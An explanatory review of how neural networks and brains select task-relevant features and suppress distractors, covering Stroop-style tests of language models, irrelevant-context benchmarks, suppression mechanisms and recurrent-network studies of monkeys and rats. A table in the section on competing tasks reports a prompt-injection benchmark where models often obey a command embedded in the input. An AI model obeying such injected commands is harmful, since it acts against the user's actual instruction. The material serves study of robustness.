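# How neural networks select task-relevant features and suppress distractors

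## What does it mean for a network to select features for a task?

Neural networks often receive inputs that support more than one answer, and an instruction settles which answer is right. In task-conditioned selection, such an instruction, or a set of examples, changes which features of the input influence the answer. The standard example, from psychology, is the word RED printed in blue ink. The right answer is "blue" when the task is to name the ink and "red" when it is to read the word, although the input is the same in both cases. *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935) reported experiments with conflicts of this kind, and the task is now named after Stroop.

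In people, the conflict between word and ink color is asymmetric. MacLeod recounts in *The Stroop Effect* that Stroop found little interference in his first experiment, when he asked people to read the words and ignore the ink color. When people have to name the ink color, they cannot ignore the word, even when instructed to.

Researchers now give the same task to neural networks. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, drew ten colour words in each of ten inks, which gave 10 images where word and ink agree and 90 where they conflict. Only the conflicting images, called incongruent trials, test selection, because a network that ignores its instruction and reads the word still gets RED in red ink right. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system prompt that tells the model to report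 the ink colours and not to read the words. Text-only models cannot see ink, so Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, replaced the ink with a colour label and told the models to report the label and ignore the word. The word misled these models far more often than it misleads people.

A feature is a property of the input or the task that a network encodes in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A distractor is information in the input that is irrelevant to the current task but could still change the answer. When the instruction changes from naming a word's ink color to reading the word, the word becomes relevant and the ink color becomes the distractor, so a network that discarded every word would name ink colors well but fail at reading.

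### Features as directions

At any stage of its computation, a network holds a list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each feature as having its own direction in the space of these vectors. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. This describes only how the vector represents features; the computation that detects them can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Because features are represented this way, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step, and the feature will then consistently excite or inhibit that neuron.

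Researchers disagree about how far this picture holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they use in two-digit addition along a spiral. Many cases support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this sort is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data.

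Teker and colleagues measured how CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into one shared vector space, represents written words and ink colours. They extracted a vector for each word and each ink colour, and found that the word vectors had a mean length of 6.36 and the ink vectors 2.99. The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.79, which makes one ink harder to tell from another. They acknowledge that their method may miss part of how CLIP encodes colour, so the ratio of lengths is rough. Still, the results suggest that two competing features can differ in strength before any instruction has acted.

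### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its result back, so each vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

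Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so information stays there until another layer deletes it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, and noted that they might do it only in some cases. For an instruction to control what gets deleted, deletion would have to be conditional in this way.

A typical layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. Leaving aside some bookkeeping, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of a head at position i as

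Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

where j runs over position i and the positions before it, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one. The head's QK part (query and key) computes the weights, by comparing the vector at i with the vector at each j. It therefore sets where the head reads. The OV part (output and value) is the matrix W_OV, which sets what the head takes from those positions and writes at i. The two are separable: a head can attend heavily to a token and still copy little of what the token's vector contains.

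The other part is the MLP, a block that transforms the vector at one position without reading any other position. It compares the vector with many learned patterns, passes each match through a nonlinear function to get a neuron's activation, and uses that activation to scale another vector, which it adds to the stream. Because the function is nonlinear, a neuron could respond to the word RED when a feature for "read the word" is also present, and stay near zero otherwise.

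After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit splits into contributions from every head, every MLP and the original embedding, as Ferrando and colleagues show. (Transformers also rescale the vector at various points, and the split is exact only if one holds that rescaling fixed.) For RED in blue ink, the relevant quantity is the answer margin, the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red", which is positive when the model favours "blue".

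### Three kinds of distractor

In the Stroop task the distractor is a competing attribute of the same item, and sentences can contain the same kind of conflict. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences like "The duck is in the canyon", which contains both an animal and an outdoor location. One task is to output X for sentences with an animal and Y for the rest; another is to output X for sentences with an outdoor location and Y for the rest. If the duck is in a museum instead, the first task requires X and the second requires Y. An instruction or labelled examples can show the model which task applies, but one example of each letter may fit both rules. The model then needs further examples that have only one of the two features.

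Irrelevant text elsewhere in the prompt poses a different problem. An arithmetic question about the price of apples might follow a paragraph on the shopkeeper's age, or a prompt might include ten documents when the question is about only one. The useful and useless information then belong to different items and usually sit at different token positions. The model has to identify the relevant passage before it can decide which property of that passage matters.

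Competing tasks and habits can also act as distractors. Suppose a prompt gives several examples of English words with their French translations, then asks for the opposite of "hot" in English. The word "hot" is relevant to both tasks, so the network should keep it, but it has to reduce the influence of the translation operation, or of the tendency towards a French answer that the examples have set up. A habit from training can interfere in the same way, such as the tendency to complete a proverb as usual when the prompt asks for an unusual ending.

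These categories overlap. The written word in a Stroop image, for example, is an attribute of the stimulus, and reading it aloud is also a well-practised habit. Still, a distractor's category limits how a network can deal with it. An attention head can ignore an irrelevant paragraph by not attending to it, but CLIP's final image vector encodes the word and the ink colour together, so no head can attend to one without the other.

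### Six ways for a distractor to lose influence

In work on neural networks, "suppression" can refer to at least six things. Stroop complained of a similar problem in 1935, when writers on his subject used "interference" and "inhibition" almost interchangeably. A small example with invented numbers shows how the meanings of "suppression" differ.

Suppose a network sees the word "red" printed in blue ink. It represents the ink with strength 1 and the word with strength 3, in directions at right angles to each other. The ink feature adds its strength to the logit of "blue" and the word feature adds its strength to the logit of "red", so the margin in favor of "blue" is ink minus word. Without any selection, the margin is 1 − 3 = −2 and the network answers "red", which is correct if the task is to read the word. If the task is to name the ink, selection must make the margin positive.

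Removal means the activations no longer encode the distractor. The word's strength is then 0, so the margin is 1 − 0 = +1. A network could do this by never computing the word's identity, or by deleting it completely at an early stage.

The activations still encode the word under attenuation, but more weakly. If the network scales the word's strength by 0.2, it falls to 0.6 and the margin is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4.

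In non-reading, the word keeps its full strength of 3, but later computation does not respond to its direction. The readout multiplies the ink by 1 and the word by 0, which gives +1. A trained model's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so an instruction can switch the readout only through other activations, such as a task feature that the instruction adds to the stream. CLIP can only use non-reading, because it computes the image vector without using the captions and then picks the caption whose vector is closest in angle. Captions about ink can change the direction CLIP compares the image vector with, but not how strongly that vector encodes the word. In the study by Teker and colleagues, this was not enough to find the right ink on most of the conflicting images.

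Non-routing requires the word to be at a different position from the one where the answer forms. Suppose the ink is already at the answer position with strength 1, and an attention head copies over only a tenth of the word's strength of 3. The word arrives with strength 0.3, so the margin is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7, while the word's own position still holds the full 3. This can happen because the head's QK part puts little weight on the word's position or because its OV part fails to copy the word's direction. Because attention weights sum to one, a head that attends more to a useful token must attend less to the others.

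Cancellation happens when a later component writes the opposite of the distractor's contribution. Here the word reaches the answer position at its full strength of 3, and a head or MLP then adds −2.5 along its direction. A strength of 0.5 remains, so the margin is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If the component wrote −3 instead, nothing of the word would remain for later layers, and cancellation would look like removal from there on. Cancellation differs from removal in that the word was fully present before an identifiable component opposed it.

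Relative suppression amplifies the ink and leaves the word's strength unchanged. If the ink's strength rises to 4, the margin is 4 − 3 = +1, although the word still pushes towards "red" as hard as before. A real transformer also rescales the vector, so amplifying the ink at one stage can look like attenuating the word at the next. With only these two features present, the vector has length √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16 before the boost and √(16 + 9) = 5 after it. If the next block first rescales the vector to length 1, the boost lowers the word's strength in that block's input from 0.95 to 0.6.

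The table lists the results, along with what a probe for the word would return in each case. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a feature from activations, and in this example it returns the word's strength. The source is where the network first holds the word, before any head moves it or any later component writes against it. The last column shows what happens to the margin if the word enters with strength 6 and everything else stays the same.

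| Mechanism | Answer margin | Probe at the source | Probe at the answer position, just before the readout | Margin with the word at strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | −2 | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| Removal | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Attenuation | +0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Non-reading | +1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Non-routing | +0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Cancellation | +0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Relative suppression | +1 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

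All six mechanisms produce the answer "blue", so a correct answer does not show which one the network used. Seeing the logits does not help much either. Removal, non-reading and relative suppression all give a margin of +1, and attenuation would give the same +0.7 as non-routing if its factor were 0.1 instead of 0.2. When models and people were misled by the same kind of lure on a memory task, Hou and colleagues likewise held that the shared effect did not establish a shared mechanism.

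The probe at the source does better, since a reading of 0 indicates removal and 0.6 indicates attenuation, but the other four mechanisms all give a reading of 3. A probe at the answer position can identify non-routing and cancellation, but only if the source reading is also known, because a reading of 0.5 at the answer position could equally come from attenuation. Non-reading and relative suppression still give the same readings and differ only in the strength of the ink, which is 1 for non-reading and 4 for relative suppression. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding information in a representation does not explain how the model uses it. Non-reading is the extreme case, because the reading is 3 but the word has no effect on the answer.

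The last column shows one reason the mechanism matters even when the answer is right. When the word becomes twice as strong, removal and non-reading protect the answer completely and non-routing still gives the right answer, but the other three mechanisms fail. Cancellation does worst in the table because its write stays at −2.5 however strong the word is. A component that always cancelled five sixths of the word would do better, though it would still leave a tie between "blue" and "red".

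A network can also combine mechanisms. Suppose it halves the word's strength at the source, to 1.5, and a head then carries over half of what is left. The word arrives with strength 0.75, so the margin is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. Either step alone would leave a margin of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network would answer incorrectly. A researcher who forced the head to carry over the full 1.5 would see the answer flip to "red" and might credit the head with all of the selection, even though the network had already halved the word's strength before the head read it.

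## How well do language models ignore what a task makes irrelevant?

Behavioural tests measure how much a distractor affects a model's answers. Researchers compare the model's results on the same task with and without the distractor, or with a distractor that agrees with the right answer and one that conflicts with it. The comparison shows how large an effect any mechanism would have to explain, but it does not identify the mechanism.

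### Competing attributes

Hou and colleagues gave their colour-label version of the Stroop task to 54 open-weight models from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The models had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, and all but three answered without reasoning first. The models were right 92.6% of the time when the word and the label agreed and 55.5% of the time when they conflicted, a drop of 37 percentage points. In an earlier study, the accuracy of people doing the ordinary version of the task fell by 5 points, from 97.6% to 92.5%.

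On conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, which accounts for more than four fifths of their errors on those items. People did so 4.2% of the time. This makes general confusion about the answer format an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that some models ignored the instruction. Of the 54 models, 51 scored above chance when word and label agreed, but a model can do that by reading the word. A model that ignores the instruction would make the same errors as one that tries to name the label but cannot suppress the word.

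The nine models with 27 billion parameters or more did much better. Conflict lowered their scores by only about 4 points more than it lowered people's, with a 95% interval from −3 to 14, and their rate of word answers exceeded the human rate by 9 points rather than 33. The interval is too wide to show that these models match people. Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between size and interference across the whole panel, so something other than size may explain why those nine did better.

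They also ran a text version of the flanker task, in which the model has to report the direction of a central arrow whose neighbours may point the other way. Over all 54 models, conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 points, against 5.9 in people, and the interval for the difference included zero. That average is misleading because only 18 models beat chance even when all the arrows agreed, and a model that guesses has little accuracy to lose. Among those 18, conflict raised the error rate by 32 points more than it did in people.

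In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Luo and colleagues found that conflict also hurt performance on Stroop and flanker tasks in many models that read images. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, reported that the leading models of the time failed the Stroop task as the list of words grew longer, and concluded that the transformer's attention lacks executive control. In one of their demonstrations, described in the PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten conflicting words with no instruction, recognised it as a Stroop test, and got seven right. One conversation without an instruction is weak evidence about how well models follow instructions. The results for the nine larger text models also count against a general limit of the architecture, although those models answered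 one item at a time rather than a whole list.

A model can also feel the pull of a distractor and still answer correctly. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this pull with prompts that give a familiar word a temporary meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The definition favours "forest", and the familiar meaning favours "hospital". In the control prompt, a word with weak associations, such as "class", replaces "doctor" in both places, while the two candidate answers stay the same. Each prompt gets the score

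S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and the interference is the average score of the control prompts minus the score of the "doctor" prompt. For one small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the scores were about 16.6 and 8.0, so the interference was 8.6. The model still rated "forest" roughly 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", and a test of accuracy would have recorded a complete success.

Wang tested 11 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 176 items with four wordings each. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the models on a logarithmic scale, which means the familiar meaning cut the new meaning's advantage by a factor of roughly 4 to 15. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed less interference. Arbitrary redefinitions, such as "doctor" as "forest", caused the most interference (3.97). Swapped opposites, such as "small" for "big", caused the least (1.16),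 though their question was also worded differently. Outside the opposites, interference was larger when the model ordinarily preferred the familiar word more strongly.

### Irrelevant text

Research on how irrelevant text affects large language models starts with *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023). They added one sentence to each of 100 easy arithmetic problems without changing the answer. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the model must calculate how much she spends on soap in a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months.

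The main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation, and the prompt contained one worked example with its reasoning steps. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4% when an irrelevant sentence was added to the problem. The model solved all of the roughly 40 versions for only 6% of the problems. Shi and colleagues had picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so any rewording might have lowered accuracy somewhat. But the content of the added sentence also mattered, since accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it was not.

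The model made two kinds of error on the soap problem. With one prompt, it wrote that Maria herself buys soap every ten months and answered $960 instead of $48. With another, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, without using the number ten. An irrelevant sentence can therefore cause an error even when its content is not used in the calculation.

Later work gave researchers more control over the distractors. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of quantities so that they could insert distractors at exact places. They found that irrelevant context affected both the models' choice of reasoning steps and their arithmetic.

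Text that looks irrelevant can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B favoured words like "love" and "football" when asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. When that prompt came after a sentence saying that Russian is the language of Russia, "Spanish" became one of the model's top answers. But unrelated or random text slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in most of the models tested.

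In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on 11 benchmarks, first without distractors and then with a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question. They filtered out distractors that might help the models answer. None of the studies in this section tested the frontier models of 2026.

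Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with a random chat and to 48.0 with a hard negative. A small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had the largest drop in the study, 80.6%. Much of that drop comes from Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can pull down sharply. This model scored 0.8 on one benchmark. The arithmetic mean of the same 11 scores falls by about 45%.

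The averages also combine very different results. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on a benchmark that requires it to combine several retrieved documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On BBQ, a test of social bias, its score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard negatives, but only to 90.0 with a random document. Lee and colleagues nonetheless cite the larger drop as evidence that even random text can make a model misaligned.

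The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more reasoning tokens the models produced and the less accurate they became. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the resemblance seems to cause the extra reasoning. Tools such as retrievers and calculators raised scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones.

Lee and colleagues also examined attention in one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant numerical details. Attention to the distractor tokens was much higher when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly, but this correlation does not show whether the attention caused the errors.

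### Competing tasks and habits

Some tasks require a model to break a familiar pattern in its prompt. In *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024) tested 11 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, on four such tasks. Three of the tasks came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. On prompt injection, for example, Llama 2 was right 49.5% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 32.7% with 13 billion.

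The table gives the median percentage of correct completions across the 11 models, with ordinary decoding and with the correction that Douglas and colleagues propose.

| Task | Instruction | Competing habit | Ordinary decoding | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Repeat the input and obey nothing in it | Obey the command in the input | 66.5 | 82.4 |
| Pattern suppression | Alternate A and B, but do not end on B | Continue the alternation | 4.8 | 18.3 |
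| Redefinition | Swap the meanings of "lawful" and "unlawful" | Use the usual meanings | 55.9 | 77.8 |
| Common sequences | Write the alphabet without D | Write D after C | 13.6 | 27.6 |

Douglas and colleagues tested how much the instruction mattered by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after removing it, along with any examples. They used total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The average distance was between 0.12 and 0.18 on the last three tasks, so the instruction hardly changed the predictions. On prompt injection it was 0.78, a large change, but many models still often obeyed the injected command.

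Their correction, prior-aware decoding, exaggerates whatever difference the instruction makes. The model produces one set of logits for the full prompt, L_O, and one for the prompt without the instruction, L_W. The next token then comes from

L = L_O + α(L_O − L_W)

where α sets the strength. Suppose the model has written "A B C" and should skip D. With the full prompt, the logits are 5 for D and 4 for E, so D wins. Without the instruction, they are 6 and 2. With α = 2, D gets 5 + 2(5 − 6) = 3 and E gets 4 + 2(4 − 2) = 8, so the model writes E.

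The formula follows from a simplifying assumption that the model's logits are a weighted average of two predictors, one that does the intended task, with weight γ, and one that continues the familiar pattern, with weight 1 − γ. Solving for the first predictor gives the formula with α = (1 − γ)/γ. An α of 2 would be exactly right if the intended task had a weight of one third. In practice nobody knows γ, and too large an α amplifies noise.

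With α = 2, performance improved in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The instruction had evidently moved the logits in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. Prior-aware decoding works much like cancellation, but the subtraction happens outside the network, so its success does not show that the network itself does anything similar.

Wang's study is the newer evidence on this kind of conflict, since swapping "small" and "big" resembles swapping "lawful" and "unlawful". The familiar meaning still influenced the later models Wang tested. But Wang measured probabilities rather than correct answers, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether newer models follow such instructions more often.

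### Does it help to tell a model to ignore the distractor?

Shi and colleagues tested this by adding a line to the prompt telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. They also tried a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence and a solution that ignored it. The table gives code-davinci-002's percent accuracy with three prompt styles, in which the worked example reasons step by step, splits the problem into smaller questions, or solves it with a short program.

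| Style of prompt | Clean problem | Irrelevant sentence | With instruction to ignore it | With example that ignores one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 62.2 |

Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information helped in every case, but recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy. The gain came from that permission, since a line that only told the model to solve grade school maths problems made no significant difference. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer helped more, raising accuracy with the step-by-step prompt to 88.1%.

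Evidence from newer models is less direct. Hou and colleagues always told their models to ignore the word, so they had no condition without the instruction for comparison. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee and colleagues tested a prompt designed to help models find and use information in large document collections, which differs from telling them to ignore a distractor. For two Qwen3 models, the prompt changed the average score by −6.2% to +2.0%, depending on the distractor.

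Training has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on problems unlike those in training. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same two Qwen3 models on example answers to noisy prompts, scores fell by roughly 30 to 40%. Reinforcement learning worked better, especially when it rewarded the model for picking out the useful information as well as for answering correctly. With hard negatives, the combined reward raised the average score from 24.6 to 33.4 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41.6 to 44.4 for the 30-billion-parameter one.

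## What did monkey recordings and small recurrent networks show about selection?

Psychologists and neuroscientists studied selection long before large language models existed. Some proposed that the task strengthens or weakens a feature before it reaches the decision circuit. Others proposed that the irrelevant feature reaches the decision circuit at full strength, but the circuit does not respond to it. Researchers have used the same set of monkey recordings to support both views.

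### Raising the gain of one pathway

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, modelled the Stroop task with a small neural network. *HiTEC*, which presents a later model of perception and action, describes their network as having two pathways, one starting from the ink colour and the other from the word. Both run through intermediate units to the same two outputs, "red" and "green". Two task units, one for naming the ink and one for reading the word, also feed the intermediate units. Switching on a task unit makes the pathway for that task dominate.

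A task unit can do this by addition if each intermediate unit has an S-shaped response curve. The curve is nearly flat when the input is very negative and steepest in the middle, so the unit's gain, which is the slope of the curve, depends on where the unit starts. In an illustrative example with the curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the intermediate units rest at −4, and a task unit adds 4 to the units in its own pathway. The ink adds 2 to its unit, and the word adds 3 because its pathway is stronger.

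When the task is to name the ink, the ink raises its unit from σ(0) = 0.50 to σ(2) = 0.88, a change of 0.38. The word raises its unit from σ(−4) = 0.02 to σ(−1) = 0.27, a change of 0.25, so the ink's effect is larger by only 0.13. When the task is to read the word, the word's change is 0.45 and the ink's is 0.10, so the word's effect is larger by 0.35.

The example has the same asymmetry between naming and reading that Stroop observed. *Control of automatic processes*, the technical-report version of the paper, attributes such differences to training, which strengthens the pathway being trained.

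The task unit here only amplifies the relevant pathway, so it suppresses the distractor only relative to the relevant feature. According to *Task conflict in the Stroop task*, a later version of the model added inhibition, so that favouring the colour pathway also weakened the distracting word pathway.

### Colour or motion

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, looked for the mechanism in macaque monkeys. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) describes the task. A monkey watched a cloud of coloured, moving dots for 750 milliseconds. It had to report the dots' overall direction in the motion context and their overall colour in the colour context. It answered by looking at a red or a green target, one on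 each side of the dots. If the dots were mostly green and drifted left while the green target was on the right, the monkey had to look left in the motion context and right in the colour context.

The targets swapped colours at random from trial to trial, so a given colour was not always on the same side. Motion and colour each came in three strengths for each of the two answers, which gives 36 combinations (6 × 6).

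Mante and colleagues recorded neurons in the frontal eye fields, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in eye movements, in two monkeys (727 neurons in one and 574 in the other). Because they had not recorded all the neurons at the same time, they averaged each neuron's activity over trials of the same type and combined the averages into one artificial population. The population's activity at any moment is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the point traces a path over the course of a trial.

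Mante and colleagues then used regression to find directions in this space that correlated with motion, colour and the monkey's choice. The paths separated along the motion direction according to the strength of the motion, whether or not motion was relevant, and the same was true of colour. Only the relevant feature made a difference along the choice direction. They concluded that the irrelevant evidence reaches the prefrontal cortex but is not integrated, meaning it is not added to the running total that determines the choice. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) used a newer method and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information there.

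To see how a circuit could do this, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on the same task. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can accumulate evidence over time. This one received noisy motion and colour signals, plus a signal for the context. The motion and colour signals were equally strong in both contexts, so the selection had to happen inside the network. After training, the network's activity followed paths similar to those of the monkeys' neurons.

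Mante and colleagues suggested that the prefrontal cortex works the same way, with selection and integration as two aspects of one process. But they had designed their network so that no selection could happen before the evidence reached it. The network also resembled the monkeys only qualitatively, as Soldado-Magraner and colleagues point out.

### The selection vector

A network that accumulates evidence must hold its total constant when no new evidence comes in. The usual model is a line attractor, a line of steady states in activity space. The position along the line represents the net evidence for one choice over the other. A brief pulse of evidence pushes the activity off the line, and the recurrent connections bring it back, often to a different point.

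Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, derive how far a pulse moves the total. Let r be the activity measured from a resting point. Close to that point it approximately follows

dr/dt = M · r

where the matrix M describes the recurrent dynamics. The eigenvectors of M are directions along which activity evolves independently, growing or shrinking as e^(λt), each with its own value of λ. Along the line λ is zero, so activity there stays where it is. In every other direction λ has a negative real part, so activity dies away. If a pulse i moves the network off the line, the only part that lasts is the part along the line, and its size is the dot product s · i, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The vector s is the selection vector. It can point in a different direction from the line itself.

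Suppose a network has two neurons, can rest wherever their activities are equal, and starts at (0, 0). A pulse of motion evidence pushes it to i = (1, 2) in both contexts. If s = (1, 0) when motion is relevant, the effect is 1×1 + 0×2 = 1, and the network settles at (1, 1). If s = (2, −1) when motion is irrelevant, the effect is 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, and the network returns to (0, 0).

The effect drops from 1 to 0 although the input has not changed. A probe applied just after the pulse would give the same result in both contexts, so this is non-reading. Because neurons respond nonlinearly, the context signal can change s by moving the network to another region of activity space, where the same connections produce different dynamics.

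The input could also change with the context. Let Δ stand for the value when a feature is relevant minus the value when it is irrelevant, and let a bar stand for the mean of the two. Pagan and colleagues write the difference in effect as

Δ(s · i) = Δi · s̄ + Δs · ī

The identity is exact because the cross terms cancel when one multiplies out the right-hand side. In the example, Δi is zero, so the first term is zero. The second is (−1, 1) · (1, 2) = 1, so all the selection comes from the selection vector.

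If s is instead (1, 0) in both contexts, and the input is (1, 2) when motion is relevant and (0, 2) when it is not, the effect again falls from 1 to 0, but the first term accounts for the whole drop. A decoder that relied on the second neuron would read 2 in both contexts and would not detect the change.

Pagan and colleagues also split the change in the input into a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it. Here Δi = (1, 0) splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and each part contributes half of the effect. The part along the line separates the contexts as soon as the pulse arrives. The perpendicular part and a change in the selection vector both separate them only as the network settles.

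### Different mechanisms fit the same recordings

Mante and Sussillo co-wrote the paper by Pagan and colleagues, which corrects their earlier analysis of the trained network. Mante and colleagues had approximated the network's dynamics in terms of each unit's activation, its value before the nonlinear response. The input vector was the same in both contexts when expressed this way, so their method could not have detected input modulation. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 new networks, repeated the analysis in terms of firing rates, and found that most still relied mainly on changes in the selection vector.

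They then engineered networks with chosen mixtures of the three components, and every mixture produced paths like those of the monkeys' neurons. The paths are therefore consistent with a change in the selection vector, but they aren't evidence for it over a change in the input. Training had led the networks to only one part of the range of possible solutions, and the monkeys' solution may lie elsewhere in that range.

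Soldado-Magraner and colleagues reached a similar result by fitting models directly to the monkey recordings. In one type of model only the recurrent dynamics changed with the context, and in another only the inputs did. Each type captured about 27% of the variance in the unsmoothed responses, and the second needed only subtle changes in its inputs. A model in which neither could change fitted substantially worse.

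To tell some of the mechanisms apart, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a task with more precisely timed stimuli. Each rat heard 1.3 seconds of clicks, about 40 per second, and every click came from the left or the right and had a high or low pitch. The context determined whether the rat had to report the more frequent side or the more frequent pitch. Because they knew when each click occurred, Pagan and colleagues could estimate how the activity moved along the choice direction after a single click, and how that movement differed between contexts.

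The results from seven rats did not point to a single mechanism. The contexts separated almost at once in some cases and gradually in others, and the two features could differ even within one rat. Where the separation was gradual, clicks near the end of a trial should have had too little time to affect the choice differently in the two contexts. The rats' behaviour fitted this prediction, with a correlation of −0.73 between the neural and behavioural measures. But the method can identify only changes in the input along the line, and cannot distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the input at right angles to the line.

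### Selection before the frontal cortex

If inputs do change with context, some of the selection could happen in sensory areas. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in recordings from other rats. These rats heard a quarter-second sound and had to respond to either its pitch or its location.

The primary auditory cortex encoded both features in both contexts, along a direction shared across contexts. When a feature was relevant and called for a response, the activity also moved along a second direction. The medial prefrontal cortex encoded only the relevant feature. This resembles non-routing, since the irrelevant feature remained in the auditory cortex.

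Barbosa and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task to find a possible mechanism. In each context, a different group of units passed on the relevant feature. The context signal shut off the other group by pushing its units to a flat part of their response curve, where the stimulus hardly changed their output. The Stroop model uses a similar mechanism, but here the flat part lay at high firing rates, so the units about to pass on a feature fired less before the sound began. Barbosa and colleagues report a matching structure in the rats' auditory cortex and call the mechanism population gating.

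The recurrent connections in Barbosa and colleagues' network were as simple as possible: they had rank one, which means that they read activity along one direction and write it along one direction. Pagan and colleagues show that a rank-one network can select only through changes in its inputs. In Barbosa and colleagues' network, the stimulus was the same in both contexts, but the effective input changed because a unit's gain multiplies whatever the unit receives. Pagan and colleagues also show that changing the selection vector takes at least rank two. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, found that rank two is enough for the task that Mante and colleagues used.

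In the rats that Pagan and colleagues studied, however, the irrelevant feature did reach the frontal cortex. Those rats also judged location or pitch, so the type of feature does not explain the difference. The brain area might, because Pagan and colleagues recorded mainly from the frontal orienting fields, the rat's counterpart to the frontal eye fields, and had only 210 neurons from the medial prefrontal cortex. Their task also differed in requiring the rats to add up evidence over more than a second.

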